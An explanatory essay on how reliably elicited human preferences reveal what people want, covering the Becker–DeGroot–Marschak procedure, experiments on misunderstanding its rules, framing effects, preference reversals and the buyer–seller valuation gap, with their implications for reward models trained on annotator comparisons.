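# How reliable are elicited human preferences as a learning signal?

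## How are preferences elicited, and how does a machine learn from them?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them a question or offering them a choice. Economists use it to set a money value on goods, market researchers use it to choose prices, and in the last decade AI developers have used it to train their systems. In economics, a *preference* is a person's ranking of outcomes. An *elicitation procedure* is any method of getting people to reveal that ranking, such as a price offer, a rating or a comparison of two answers. The observer sees only the person's response and has to infer the ranking from it.

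Suppose a host asks a guest whether she would like tea or coffee. The guest prefers fresh coffee to tea, and tea to instant coffee. She wrongly believes the house has only instant coffee, so she says "tea". The host concludes that she likes tea better than coffee and buys tea for her next visit. Four separate things contributed to this mistake: what the guest wants, what she believes each answer will get her, the answer she gives, and what the host infers from it. Her answer was honest, and it was sensible given her belief. If she had known there was fresh coffee, she would have said "coffee", even though her ranking of the drinks would have been the same.

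Hausman (2023) argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so an observer who knows nothing about a person's beliefs cannot infer her preferences from her choices. She may prefer one thing but choose another because she thinks the first is unavailable.

### Stated and revealed preference

A *stated* preference is what a person reports when asked, for instance on a survey. A *revealed* preference is the ranking that an observer infers from the person's choices. Some economists define a preference as nothing more than the ranking implicit in what a person chooses, a view that *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman, 2012) examines. This definition would remove the gap between answer and preference, but Hausman points out two problems with it. Every explanation of a choice would become trivial (David took the apple because he preferred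 the apple), and people would have no preferences about outcomes that only somebody else can pick, although anyone who plays a game against an opponent has such preferences.

People often say one thing and do another. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, reviews this gap between attitude and behaviour. Behaviour is a less reliable guide to preferences than it looks, because it also reflects habit and fatigue. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a smart pantry that records what its owner eats. The owner takes the Doritos whenever they are within reach, so the software registers a preference for Doritos, although the owner would rather eat better and is giving in to habit. The same chapter mentions doctors whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. Software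 trained on all their decisions alike would learn the effects of late-afternoon fatigue as if they were medical judgment.

*Value learning* is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence of this kind and act on it, instead of following a goal that programmers write down in advance. It is attractive because many goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a usable formula for a helpful reply, for example, but most people can tell which of two replies is more helpful. Li notes that most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that a system that follows human preferences also follows human values. Philosophers dispute that assumption. But someone must first infer people's preferences from their answers, a problem economists were working on decades before anyone trained a language model.

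### Making the truth the best answer

If a stranger asks what you would accept for your coffee mug, you may not answer truthfully. If he wants to buy it, you will probably name more than the lowest price you would take, and if he is only conducting a survey, you can give any number because your answer has no consequences for you. An elicitation procedure is *incentive-compatible* when a respondent who understands it does best by answering truthfully. The standard example for a single person and a single good is the BDM procedure, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), they wanted to estimate from a sequence of responses how much a given amount of a commodity, such as money, was worth to a person.

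In the selling version, the owner of an item states the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as her stated price, she sells at the drawn price, and otherwise she keeps the item. In the buying version, the respondent states the most he would pay. If the drawn price is no higher than that, he buys at the drawn price, and otherwise he keeps his money. Economists call the seller's true minimum her willingness to accept (WTA) and the buyer's true maximum his willingness to pay (WTP).

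To see why the seller should tell the truth, let *v* be the sum she values exactly as much as the item, *s* the price she states, and *p* the price drawn.

Suppose the seller asks for too much, so that *s* is above *v*. If *p* is below *v*, she keeps the item, and if *p* is at least *s*, she sells it for *p*. Both outcomes are the same as if she had stated *v*. The exaggeration matters only when *p* is between *v* and *s*. She then keeps an item worth *v* that she would have sold for *p* had she stated *v*, so she misses a gain of *p* − *v*.

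Now suppose her offer *s* is below her value *v*. If the drawn price *p* is below *s* or above *v*, the outcome is the same as with a true offer. If *p* falls between *s* and *v*, she has to sell the item for less than it is worth to her, and she loses *v* − *p*. So a false offer never does better than the true one, and at some prices it does worse. The same reasoning applies to a buyer, who may have to pay more than the item is worth to him if he bids above his value, and may miss a bargain if he bids below it.

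All of this depends on the stated price determining whether a trade happens but not its terms. *Aggregation* gives the same argument for the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

To see how large the incentive is, suppose the mug is worth $6 to its owner and every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely. The gains below are relative to keeping the mug.

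| Price the owner states | If the draw is $5 | If the draw is $7 | Average gain over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | sells, loses $1 | sells, gains $1 | $0.60 |
| $6 (the truth) | keeps the mug | sells, gains $1 | $0.80 |
| $8 | keeps the mug | keeps the mug, misses $1 | $0.60 |

With these prices, misstating her value by *d* dollars costs the owner *d*²/20 dollars on average, provided her stated price stays within the range. An error of $2 costs her 20 cents, and an error of $1 costs her 5 cents. She does best by stating her true value, but she loses little if she is slightly off.

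Goethe used an early relative of the method in 1797, when he offered a publisher his new poem *Hermann and Dorothea*. He left a sealed minimum price with his lawyer. If the publisher's offer exceeded the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum. Otherwise, he would not get the poem. The lawyer leaked the figure, so Goethe could no longer learn from the offer what the poem was worth to the publisher.

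Economists trust such procedures more than unpaid answers because a wrong answer can leave the respondent worse off. In an unpaid survey, a person can say she would give $50 to protect a wetland because it feels good to say so, and never have to pay. She can also answer without thinking. Under BDM, both kinds of answer carry an expected loss. But the guarantee holds only if the owner knows what the mug is worth to her, believes the rules as the experimenter states them, and understands what they imply. Believing and understanding the rules is a lot to expect of someone new to the procedure. Researchers therefore distinguish incentive compatibility in theory from *behavioral* incentive compatibility, which means that a procedure's incentives lead real respondents to answer truthfully.

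### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known use of elicited preferences in AI is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the technique behind the success of the first ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. They first train it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds to requests instead of continuing their text.

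The next step is to collect comparisons. Suppose a user writes that he has a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The model produces two replies. One briskly tells him to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful and suggests a single practice run before bed. An *annotator*, a person who rates or compares AI outputs to produce training data, marks which reply is better. Many interfaces also record how much better it is, and some early work used an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". Most developers then discard that information and keep only which reply the annotator chose. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

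The developers train a *reward model* on a large collection of such verdicts. It is usually a copy of the language model, modified to take a request and a reply and output a single number, the reply's score. In the last stage, the language model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. No one reads most of these replies. The reward model stands in for the annotators, and the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model has learned from their answers to score highly, whether or not the developers wanted it. Lambert calls the resulting signal at best a proxy for the real objective.

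To turn verdicts into scores, the developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the formula that many chess federations use to rate players. If *r*A and *r*B are the scores of two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training sets the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

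In Lambert's account, the formula assumes that each reply has an underlying strength and that the observed choices are a noisy reflection of it. When 27 people in 100 choose B, the model treats their answers as chance departures from a stable value that all 100 share, rather than as a sign that they want something different from the other 73. Becker and colleagues worked with a related idea in 1964, partly to test a model that predicts the probability of a choice rather than the choice itself. Few specialists take the assumption literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, presents Bradley–Terry as a local approximation that makes no claim that human values lie on a single scale, and warns that the data do not fully determine the scores for replies unlike those the annotators saw.

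How much harm the approximation does depends on the kind of error in the answers. *Random* error has no consistent direction and shrinks as answers accumulate, while *systematic* error favours one side and remains however many answers are collected. Suppose two replies have equal merit, but annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time because length looks like effort. A hundred comparisons will put the longer reply's share at 60%, give or take about 5 percentage points, and ten thousand will narrow the margin to half a point. The longer reply's fitted lead settles at about 0.4 when it should be zero, and extra data only make that wrong estimate more precise. Lambert lists verbosity among the common biases in preference data, along with a taste for certain formatting and for replies that agree with the user. Pure carelessness does less harm. If a fifth of the annotators toss a coin on every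 pair, the gaps between scores shrink, but the better reply still wins more often than it loses.

### What the annotator stands to gain

Ordinary annotation lacks the incentive compatibility that made economists trust answers from the BDM procedure. Lambert describes how the developers of the most popular models get their data. A developer agrees on long written instructions with a vendor that has a professional workforce, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. A contract worth about half a million dollars counts as small. The annotator is paid for the work but does not take home the reply she chose, so a truthful verdict leaves her no better off than an untruthful one that passes inspection. In longer sessions the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, which gives her choice some consequence, but hardly one that would make the truth her best answer.

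The answers may still be truthful. Someone asked which of two replies reads better has little reason to lie, and how consistent annotators are in practice has to be measured. But annotation carries no penalty for rushing or for guessing what a supervisor would like to see, and rewarding accuracy does not always create one. *Aggregation* describes a study of peer grading by Hartline and colleagues in which one scoring rule could give a student grader 96% for accuracy for grading every piece of work at 80%, without distinguishing good work from bad.

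It is also somewhat unclear whose preference the annotator is reporting. The mug's owner says what the mug is worth to her, but an annotator with long instructions may be reporting her own taste, the developer's policy as she understands it, or a blend of the two. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

### Two ways for the inference to fail

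If the owner of the $6 mug states $8, she may have misread the procedure. The *game form* is the rule that connects each possible answer to its consequences, and a respondent who misunderstands that rule has a *game-form misconception*. If she thinks she will receive the price she names, as in ordinary haggling, then $8 is a sensible answer, but an observer who takes it for her valuation overestimates it by $2. She is in the same position as the guest who said "tea". In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) found this kind of mistake in a simple experiment with a card worth a known $2, and concluded that choices should not be read as revealed preferences without qualification. An annotator can make the same kind of mistake, for instance by favouring the safer-looking reply because she wrongly believes a reviewer will mark her down for choosing the other.

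The other possibility is that she understood the rules perfectly and her preference varies with context. Standard economic theory assumes that preferences don't. Hausman, who counts this assumption among the axioms behind the usual model of choice, gives the counterexample of a person who prefers bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. We can save the axiom by treating "bread with butter in the house" and "bread without" as different options. But by the same reasoning, when someone is offered a second scoop of ice cream, the options must also include the dinner he has just eaten, how full he is and his diet. Eventually he is ranking complete states of the world rather than desserts, and we can predict little about his next choice from this one. A reward model can't make such distinctions, because its score depends only on the request and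 the reply. If an annotator's verdict depended on the other reply on the screen, or on the forty pairs she had judged before lunch, training can only treat that as noise or attribute it to the text.

The recorded price is $8 in both cases. Cason and Plott warn that mistakes about the rules can look like unusual preferences, and a developer inspecting a file of comparisons is no better able than they were to tell the two apart. A clearer account of the rules should bring the confused owner's price down to $6, but it won't help with an owner who values the mug at $6 on an ordinary day and at $8 just after someone has admired it. For her, it isn't obvious which value a learning system should learn.

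## What happens when a procedure measures a preference that is already known?

An observer can't check the mug owner's $8, because only she knows what the mug is worth to her. Economists avoid this problem by setting the value themselves. They give a participant a card and promise to redeem it at the end for a known sum, say $2. The card has no other use, so anyone who prefers more money to less values it at exactly $2. Economists call this an *induced value*. If the participant then states a different price, the experimenter knows how far off it is.

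### A card worth two dollars

Cason and Plott gave a card of this kind to 245 students in introductory classes, who received no participation fee. Each student wrote on the front the lowest price at which she would sell the card. She then turned it over and removed a strip of tape that hid a random price between zero and an upper limit, which ranged from $4 to $8. Under the BDM rules for sellers, she either sold the card at the hidden price or kept it and redeemed it for $2. She then repeated the exercise with a second card.

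The best offer is therefore $2. Only 16.7% of the students, about 41 people, came within 5 cents of it on the first card. On the second card, after they had seen how their first offer turned out, 31.1% did. The average wrong offer rose with the upper limit, which has no bearing on what the card is worth, so careless slips around a true value of $2 don't obviously explain the errors.

The students learned little from seeing the hidden price. Someone who asks $3 for the $2 card loses money only if the price lands between $2 and $3, which happens one time in four with a limit of $4 and one time in eight with a limit of $8. Only 28% of the students who made a mistake could see from the price that the mistake had cost them money. A student who asked for $4 and found $6 under the tape would earn three times the card's value and have no reason from that result to ask for less next time.

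### The price of a mistake

Perhaps the students understood the rules and had too little reason to be careful. To see how little, let *M* be the upper limit and *b* the offer, and let every price between zero and *M* be equally likely. With probability *b*/*M* the price falls below the offer and the seller redeems the card for $2. With probability (*M* − *b*)/*M* she sells, at a price that averages (*M* + *b*)/2. Her expected payoff is therefore

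(1/*M*)[2*b* + (*M*² − *b*²)/2]

The seller's expected earnings are highest at *b* = 2 for every upper limit in the experiment. Any other offer costs her (*b* − 2)²/(2*M*) on average. When *M* is 4, an offer of $3 costs her 12.5 cents, or 5% of the $2.50 a truthful seller can expect. When *M* is 8, the same offer costs her 6.25 cents, or about 1.5% of the $4.25 a truthful seller can expect.

The penalty for straying from $2 is weak, and it gets weaker as the limit rises. That could produce the pattern in the offers without any misunderstanding. A seller who is careless about her own interest will stray further from $2 when she loses less by it, and a higher limit gives her more room above $2, while her offer still can't go below zero. But a weak penalty only explains why someone wouldn't work hard to find the best offer. It explains less well why so few students chose the easy answer of $2,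 which they knew the card was worth.

*Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) varied the incentive directly in three experiments with more than 3,800 participants in total. They changed, among other things, the chance that a participant would receive the money. Someone with one chance in a hundred of receiving it faces a hundredth of the usual penalty for a wrong offer. If weak penalties caused the errors, the errors should have got worse as payment became less likely, but they did not. Wrong offers depended on the value of the card and the range of prices, and neither the chance of payment nor the payment method made a difference. Much larger sums might still make people more careful, but within the range that experimenters normally pay, weak penalties don't seem to be the main cause.

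### Being paid what you ask

Cason and Plott's own explanation is that many students expected to receive the price they named, as the mug's owner might. That is the rule in a *first-price* auction. For a student with this first-price misconception, the expected payoff seems to be

(1/*M*)[2*b* + *b*(*M* − *b*)]

A higher offer now earns more if the card sells but makes a sale less likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2 + *M* − 2*b* = 0, so the best offer is 1 + *M*/2. Unlike the truthful offer, it rises with the upper limit.

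| Upper limit | Best offer under the real rules | Best offer if she expects to receive her own price | What that offer really costs her, on average | Average offer of someone who guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2 | $3 | 12.5 cents | $2 |
| $6 | $2 | $4 | 33 cents | $3 |
| $8 | $2 | $5 | 56 cents | $4 |

The misconception also makes an honest offer look less profitable than a higher one. With a limit of $8, this student believes that an honest offer of $2 will always earn her $2 and that an offer of $5 will earn her about $3.12 on average. She therefore expects to gain $1.12 by asking for $5, but she actually loses 56 cents on average.

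Students who read the rules correctly would offer $2 at every limit, so a correct reading can't explain why average offers rise with the limit. The first-price misconception correctly predicts the rise, but at some limits its predicted best offer is higher than the average of the students' wrong offers. We would expect this overshoot if some of the wrong offers were guesses. Random offers between zero and the limit *M* average *M*/2, which is a dollar less than the first-price prediction at every limit and rises at the same rate. A rising average alone therefore can't distinguish people who misread the game from people who had no idea what to do.

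Cason and Plott estimated how common the misconception was with a *mixture model*, which treats the offers as a blend from two groups, one that understands the rules and one that believes it is in a first-price auction. Both groups make errors. With a limit of $8, an offer of $2.20 almost certainly came from someone who understood, and an offer of $4.80 is far more likely to have come from someone who expected to receive that amount. The model is fitted by finding the blend that makes the whole set of offers most probable. On this estimate, about 65% of first-round offers and 42% of second-round offers fit the misconception better. The drop matches the rise in correct offers between the two cards. But because the model has only two groups, a guess of $4 or $5 counts towards the misconception. The 65% is therefore safer as a comparison between the two explanations than as a count of students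 who held the mistaken belief.

The students gave more direct evidence of the misconception after removing the tape, when they had to write down how much they were owed. They got the amount wrong on 29 cards, and some claimed the price they had asked for, which comes close to stating the misconception outright. Although 29 is a small number next to an estimate of 65%, most cards could not have revealed the mistake. A student who kept her card was owed $2 under either reading of the rules, and a student who made the best first-price offer would sell only 25% of the time with a limit of $4 and 37.5% of the time with a limit of $8. Others may have worked out the real rule once they saw a price. The wrong cards therefore show that the misconception exists, but not how many students had it.

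### Can people play the game they think they are playing?

If students mistake the BDM procedure for a first-price auction, they should do well in a real first-price auction. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. They repeated the original experiment and broadly confirmed its result, with an even lower share of correct offers (7.9%). They then compared offers across four treatments, including real first-price auctions. Some participants saw both games at once and were warned that they were different, but still treated them as the same task.

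How people played the first-price auction weakens what looks like strong support for Cason and Plott. The pattern of misconception that fits the BDM offers could not also explain the choices in the closely related treatments. In the working-paper version of *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, the same economists conclude that people must at least have other misconceptions.

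The test may be too hard for the participants. Finding the best first-price offer takes some calculus or a good deal of practice, so a student might sincerely expect to receive her own price and still ask for $3 when she should ask for $5. This objection is fair, but it also weakens the original argument. The formula 1 + *M*/2 predicts misreaders' offers only if they are good at the game they believe they are playing. If they aren't, they could ask for almost any amount above $2, and researchers can't use the formula to identify them.

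Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, reasoned that if people replace a hard game with an easier one, they should do so more often when their minds are busy. In 2018 they recruited 269 undergraduates in Athens and gave each a card worth €5, with a random price between zero and €8. About half were in the BDM procedure, where the best offer is €5, and the others were in a first-price auction, where it is €6.50. The instructions differed in one phrase, which told participants that they could sell "at the posted price" in the BDM procedure or "at your offer price" in the auction.

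Before making an offer, each participant had four seconds to memorise either one letter or a string of six, and could earn €8 for recalling it correctly. Holding six letters in mind made BDM offers closer to random rather than pushing them towards €6.50. This mainly affected participants who had scored low on a test of abstract reasoning. The extra load did little harm in the first-price auction. Drichoutis and Nayga found no evidence that people mistook one game for the other. This doesn't rule out that some did, because overloading people's memory may create a kind of confusion that Cason and Plott's students, who had nothing to memorise, did not have. It does show that the BDM procedure is hard enough for people to lose track of its rules when they are busy remembering something else, without following any other rules instead.

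### Right order, wrong amounts

A procedure that gets amounts wrong might still rank things correctly. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, tested this with 150 participants at a laboratory in Potsdam. Half received a virtual object worth 60 units of experimental money, and the other half received one worth 30. Each unit could be exchanged for one euro cent. The random price was between 0 and 100 units. The instructions were short and contained no examples.

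Only 10 of 75 people gave the best answer when the object was worth 60, and only 4 of 75 did when it was worth 30. The average offers were 73.15 and 54.27, so both groups asked for too much on average, but the group with the more valuable object asked for more. Späth concludes that economists can use the BDM procedure to compare goods even when they can't trust it to value a single one. But the measured gap between the objects was about 19 units and the true gap was 30, so the procedure understated the difference by more than a third.

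Späth's results fit the first-price explanation fairly well, though he did not set out to test it. A seller who expects to receive her own price should ask for 80 units for the object worth 60, and 80 was the most common offer in that group. For the object worth 30, she should ask for 65, and the most common offers were 50 and 60. In both groups, the average offer was about two-thirds of the way from the true value to the first-price offer. People who spent longer reading the instructions were also more likely to give the best answer, as one would expect if misunderstanding contributed to the errors, although careful readers may differ from hasty ones in other ways. The penalty was again tiny, since asking for 54 units for an object worth 30 cost a participant about 3 euro cents on average.

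The procedure did better in a field experiment in Uganda by Burchardi and colleagues, where, according to Späth, about 86% of bids were rational. So the procedure can work, and how well it works may depend a great deal on how experimenters explain and run it.

### Following the range

The handbook chapter *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' stated prices tend to move with the highest price the experimenter might draw. This problem arose well before anyone attributed it to first-price auctions. The chapter warns that studies with upper limits far above anything a real buyer would pay may have produced biased valuations. According to the chapter, experimenters were so confident in the procedure that they often told participants that stating their true value was in their own interest.

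One explanation is *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. In another laboratory experiment, Drichoutis and Nayga, with a co-author, separately varied the highest possible price, the largest possible loss and the distribution of prices. Bids responded to the highest price and to what participants expected, but not to the largest possible loss. A first-price misconception does not easily explain why bids responded to the highest price. It gives sellers a reason to follow the limit, but a buyer who thinks he will pay his own bid should offer half of what the item is worth to him, whether evenly spread prices run up to $6 or $12.

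In *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan*, Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025) proposed a different reason for sellers to follow the limit, which is that they dislike uncertainty. They planned to have 300 people sell a $3 card three times, with limits of $4, $6 and $12 in random order. Someone who asks for the full $12 is practically certain to keep her card and collect $3, so a nervous seller might raise her offer to make the outcome more predictable. She can remove much more variation this way when the limit is $12 than when it is $4.

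This kind of caution is odd because the truthful seller never gets less than $3 either, since she keeps the card at low prices and sells it at higher ones. The nervous seller only gives up the chance of getting more. The hypothesis therefore works only for people who dislike variation itself, including pleasant surprises. To test whether attitudes to risk mattered, the researchers planned a second task with 100 boxes on a screen. Each box holds 10 cents except one, which holds a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Participants decide how many boxes to collect, and cautious people stop early.

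*BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026), the plan for a follow-up experiment, reports the first results. Offers rose with the limit, as the researchers had expected, but the size of the shift was unrelated to people's attitudes to risk. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas above, with a value of $3 instead of $2.

| Upper limit | True value of the card | Average offer | Middle of the range | Best offer if the seller expects to receive her own price |
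|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $3 | $2.68 | $2 | $3.50 |
| $6 | $3 | $3.41 | $3 | $4.50 |
| $12 | $3 | $5.45 | $6 | $7.50 |

These averages put Späth's more hopeful conclusion in doubt. A $3 card sold under a $12 limit looks more valuable than a $5 card whose owner reports its true value. The ranking of goods is reliable only if the experimenter uses the same range for all of them, and even then the range affects how far apart their values appear.

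The averages also allow a rough estimate of how many participants held the first-price misconception, the belief that a seller receives her own price. With the $6 limit, the true value is also the middle of the range, so people who guess or drift towards the middle average $3, just as truth-tellers do. Someone with the misconception should ask for $4.50. If such people account for the whole excess of 41 cents over $3, they make up about 27% of the participants. In the earlier data from Drichoutis and colleagues, the average for the same card and limit was $3.16, which gives about 11% by the same calculation. The true share could be higher, because people with the misconception may ask for less than $4.50, but both figures are far below 65%.

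The misconception does not explain the low offers made with the $4 limit. A seller who expects to receive her own price has no reason to ask for less than the card is worth, yet the average offer was 32 cents too low. Offers were probably pulled down toward $2, the middle of the range.

Some sellers do hold the first-price misconception, as the payment cards show, and Späth's results suggest that it may be common when instructions are brief. But it doesn't explain in general why people get the BDM procedure wrong. Many participants seem to have no definite theory of the game and take their number partly from the range in front of them. This makes their answers hard to correct afterwards. A formula could correct for a known misreading, but not for a mixture of misreading, anchoring and guesswork. Cason and Plott's broader warning about choice data doesn't depend on which mistake people made,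 since a $3 card had not become more valuable to the people who asked for $5.45 for it.

In *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, the follow-up experiment, Drichoutis, Horlick and Palma (2026) keep the range fixed at $0 to $12 and vary the value of the card ($3, $6 or $9). They planned to test 75 people, each of whom must first answer 11 comprehension questions correctly. They scheduled the sessions for 23 to 25 February 2026, and their registry entry from that month gives no results. They predict that offers will drift towards the middle, so that people ask too much for the $3 card, too little for the $9 card and about the right amount for the $6 card. Sellers with the first-price misconception, who expect to receive the price they name, would instead ask for $7.50, $9 and $10.50, which is too much in every case. The $6 card will be the most informative, because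 drift and guesswork both leave its average offer at $6. An average clearly above that would suggest that some sellers still have the misconception.

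## Are framing effects preferences or mistakes?

When the owner of a card worth $3 asks $5.45 for it, her answer is clearly wrong. Most questions have no known correct answer to check against. If people answer differently when a question is reworded, the new wording may have changed what they want or what effect they think their answers will have.

A *framing effect* is a change in choice that occurs when the description changes but the outcomes stay the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that these effects reflect people's preferences, which depend on the description. Their colleagues Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic added that people often have no settled ranking of the options. They instead form a *constructed preference* while answering, based on whatever the question makes prominent. If they are right, asking more carefully will not uncover the true answer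 in those cases, because there was none before the question.

Cason and Plott defend the view that framing effects are mistakes. They argue that a person's choice depends on both her preferences and her understanding of the game form, the rules that link choices to outcomes, so a new frame may change her choice by changing only her understanding. Framing theory also makes mistakes hard to detect because it assumes people can have different preferences under each description. Under that theory, a student who asks $4 for a $2 card values it at $4 in that frame. We can tell this is absurd only because the card's value is fixed. Cason and Plott's argument shows that framing effects can be mistakes, but whether it explains the famous ones depends on the details of each.

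### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and respondents must choose between two programmes. In the first version, programme A will save 200 people. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read a second version, in which 400 people will die under programme C. Programme D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A.

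Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. When the options are described by how many people will be saved, the reference point is 600 deaths, so 200 survivors are a gain worth securing. When they are described by how many will die, the reference point is no deaths, and people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. As Uri Simonsohn points out on the blog Data Colada, random answers to a choice between two options pull the totals towards an even split. If some respondents were guessing, the gap between 72% and 22% understates the effect among the others.

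Respondents can't misread a payment rule here, since nobody gets anything, but they can still misunderstand the outcomes. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. A reader who takes "200" to mean "at least 200" has good reason to prefer A to C. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (Mandel, 2014) found that many people did read it that way and that the framing effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly". *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (Chick, Reyna and Corbin, 2016) removed the ambiguity and still found the effect. Ambiguous wording may therefore contribute to the effect, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

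Kahneman and Tversky did not think both answers to the disease problem were sound. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) they describe people who have seen both versions and still want to avoid risk when the outcomes are described as lives saved and take risks when they are described as lives lost. These people also want their answers to agree. Kahneman and Tversky compare the effect to an optical illusion, which persists after someone has explained it. Someone drawn to both answers has all the facts and still doesn't know which programme she prefers.

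### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic's main evidence comes from bets. One bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The other gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the first bet over the second, yet many of them set a higher minimum selling price for the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported this *preference reversal* in 1971 and later found it again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

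A reversal is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from choices, because a single ranking can't put each bet above the other. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, confusion, and participants' distrust of experimenters who were psychologists. One group of participants received a flat fee, while the other played for real money and stated its selling prices under the BDM procedure.

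The reversals persisted when people played for real money. In the flat-fee group, people who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 70% in the real-money group. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, occurred 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Grether and Plott also worried that the word "sell" might lead people, out of habit, to ask for more than a bet was worth. They therefore asked another group what sum of money would be exactly as good as the bet, and the reversals still occurred.

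The misunderstanding of the BDM procedure that many students showed with the $2 card could not by itself explain the reversals. If prices run evenly from zero to *M*, a seller who expects to receive her own price should ask for (*v* + *M*)/2 for a bet she values at *v*. With a limit of $10, she asks for $6.90 for a bet worth $3.80 and $6.75 for one worth $3.50. Both prices are far too high, but they are still in the right order. The order also stays the same if she moves her prices part of the way towards the middle of the range. To reverse it, something has to raise the price of the long shot more than the price of the safe bet.

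In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested why people often choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Participants chose between the bets, priced each one, and chose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Someone who prices the long shot at $5 but takes $4 in cash over it has overpriced it by her own standard. Overpricing of long shots accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) for only about a tenth. The researchers' explanation is that asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the bet's dollar prize, so people start from the $16 they could win and don't adjust down far enough.

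This suggests an error in pricing, but it gives no reason to treat the choice against cash as the person's true view. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, a draft economics paper, offers another explanation that doesn't assume a special taste for either bet. In its model, options are easier to compare when they share features or when one is close to being better in every respect. The two bets share little and neither is better in every respect, so people find them hard to compare, and that difficulty leads to reversals.

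Reversals can also cost money. A trader could sell the long shot to someone at her own high price, swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back at her low price. Chu and Chu (1990) traded this way with people who had shown reversals, and most stopped reversing after a few rounds. Someone who believes preferences are stable will say that these people noticed a mistake. Slovic could reply that the losses taught them to keep their prices consistent, which they could do without having had a ranking beforehand.

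### The gap between buyers and sellers

The longest dispute is about experiments with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half of a group of students. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 to sell the mug, while the typical non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75 for one. When they instead used tokens with assigned cash values, trade went much as standard theory predicts. They concluded that owning a mug makes people value it more, which economists call the *endowment effect*. The usual explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases, and an owner who sells counts the mug as a loss.

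A misunderstanding could produce the same gap. Suppose everyone values a card at exactly $2, prices run evenly from zero to $6, and everyone mistakenly expects to trade at the price they name. To maximize their expected gain, sellers should ask for $4 and buyers should bid $1. Willingness to accept would appear to be four times willingness to pay, although owning the card doesn't change its value to anyone.

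In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) tested whether better procedures would remove the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. They used the BDM procedure, explained with worked examples why stating one's true value is the best answer, gave participants paid practice with lotteries, and kept decisions anonymous. Buyers then offered at least as much for mugs, on average, as sellers asked. Plott and Zeiler concluded that the gap came from misconceptions about the procedure, not from a preference for what one already owns. Because they changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which of them removed the gap, or whether all of them worked by improving people's understanding.

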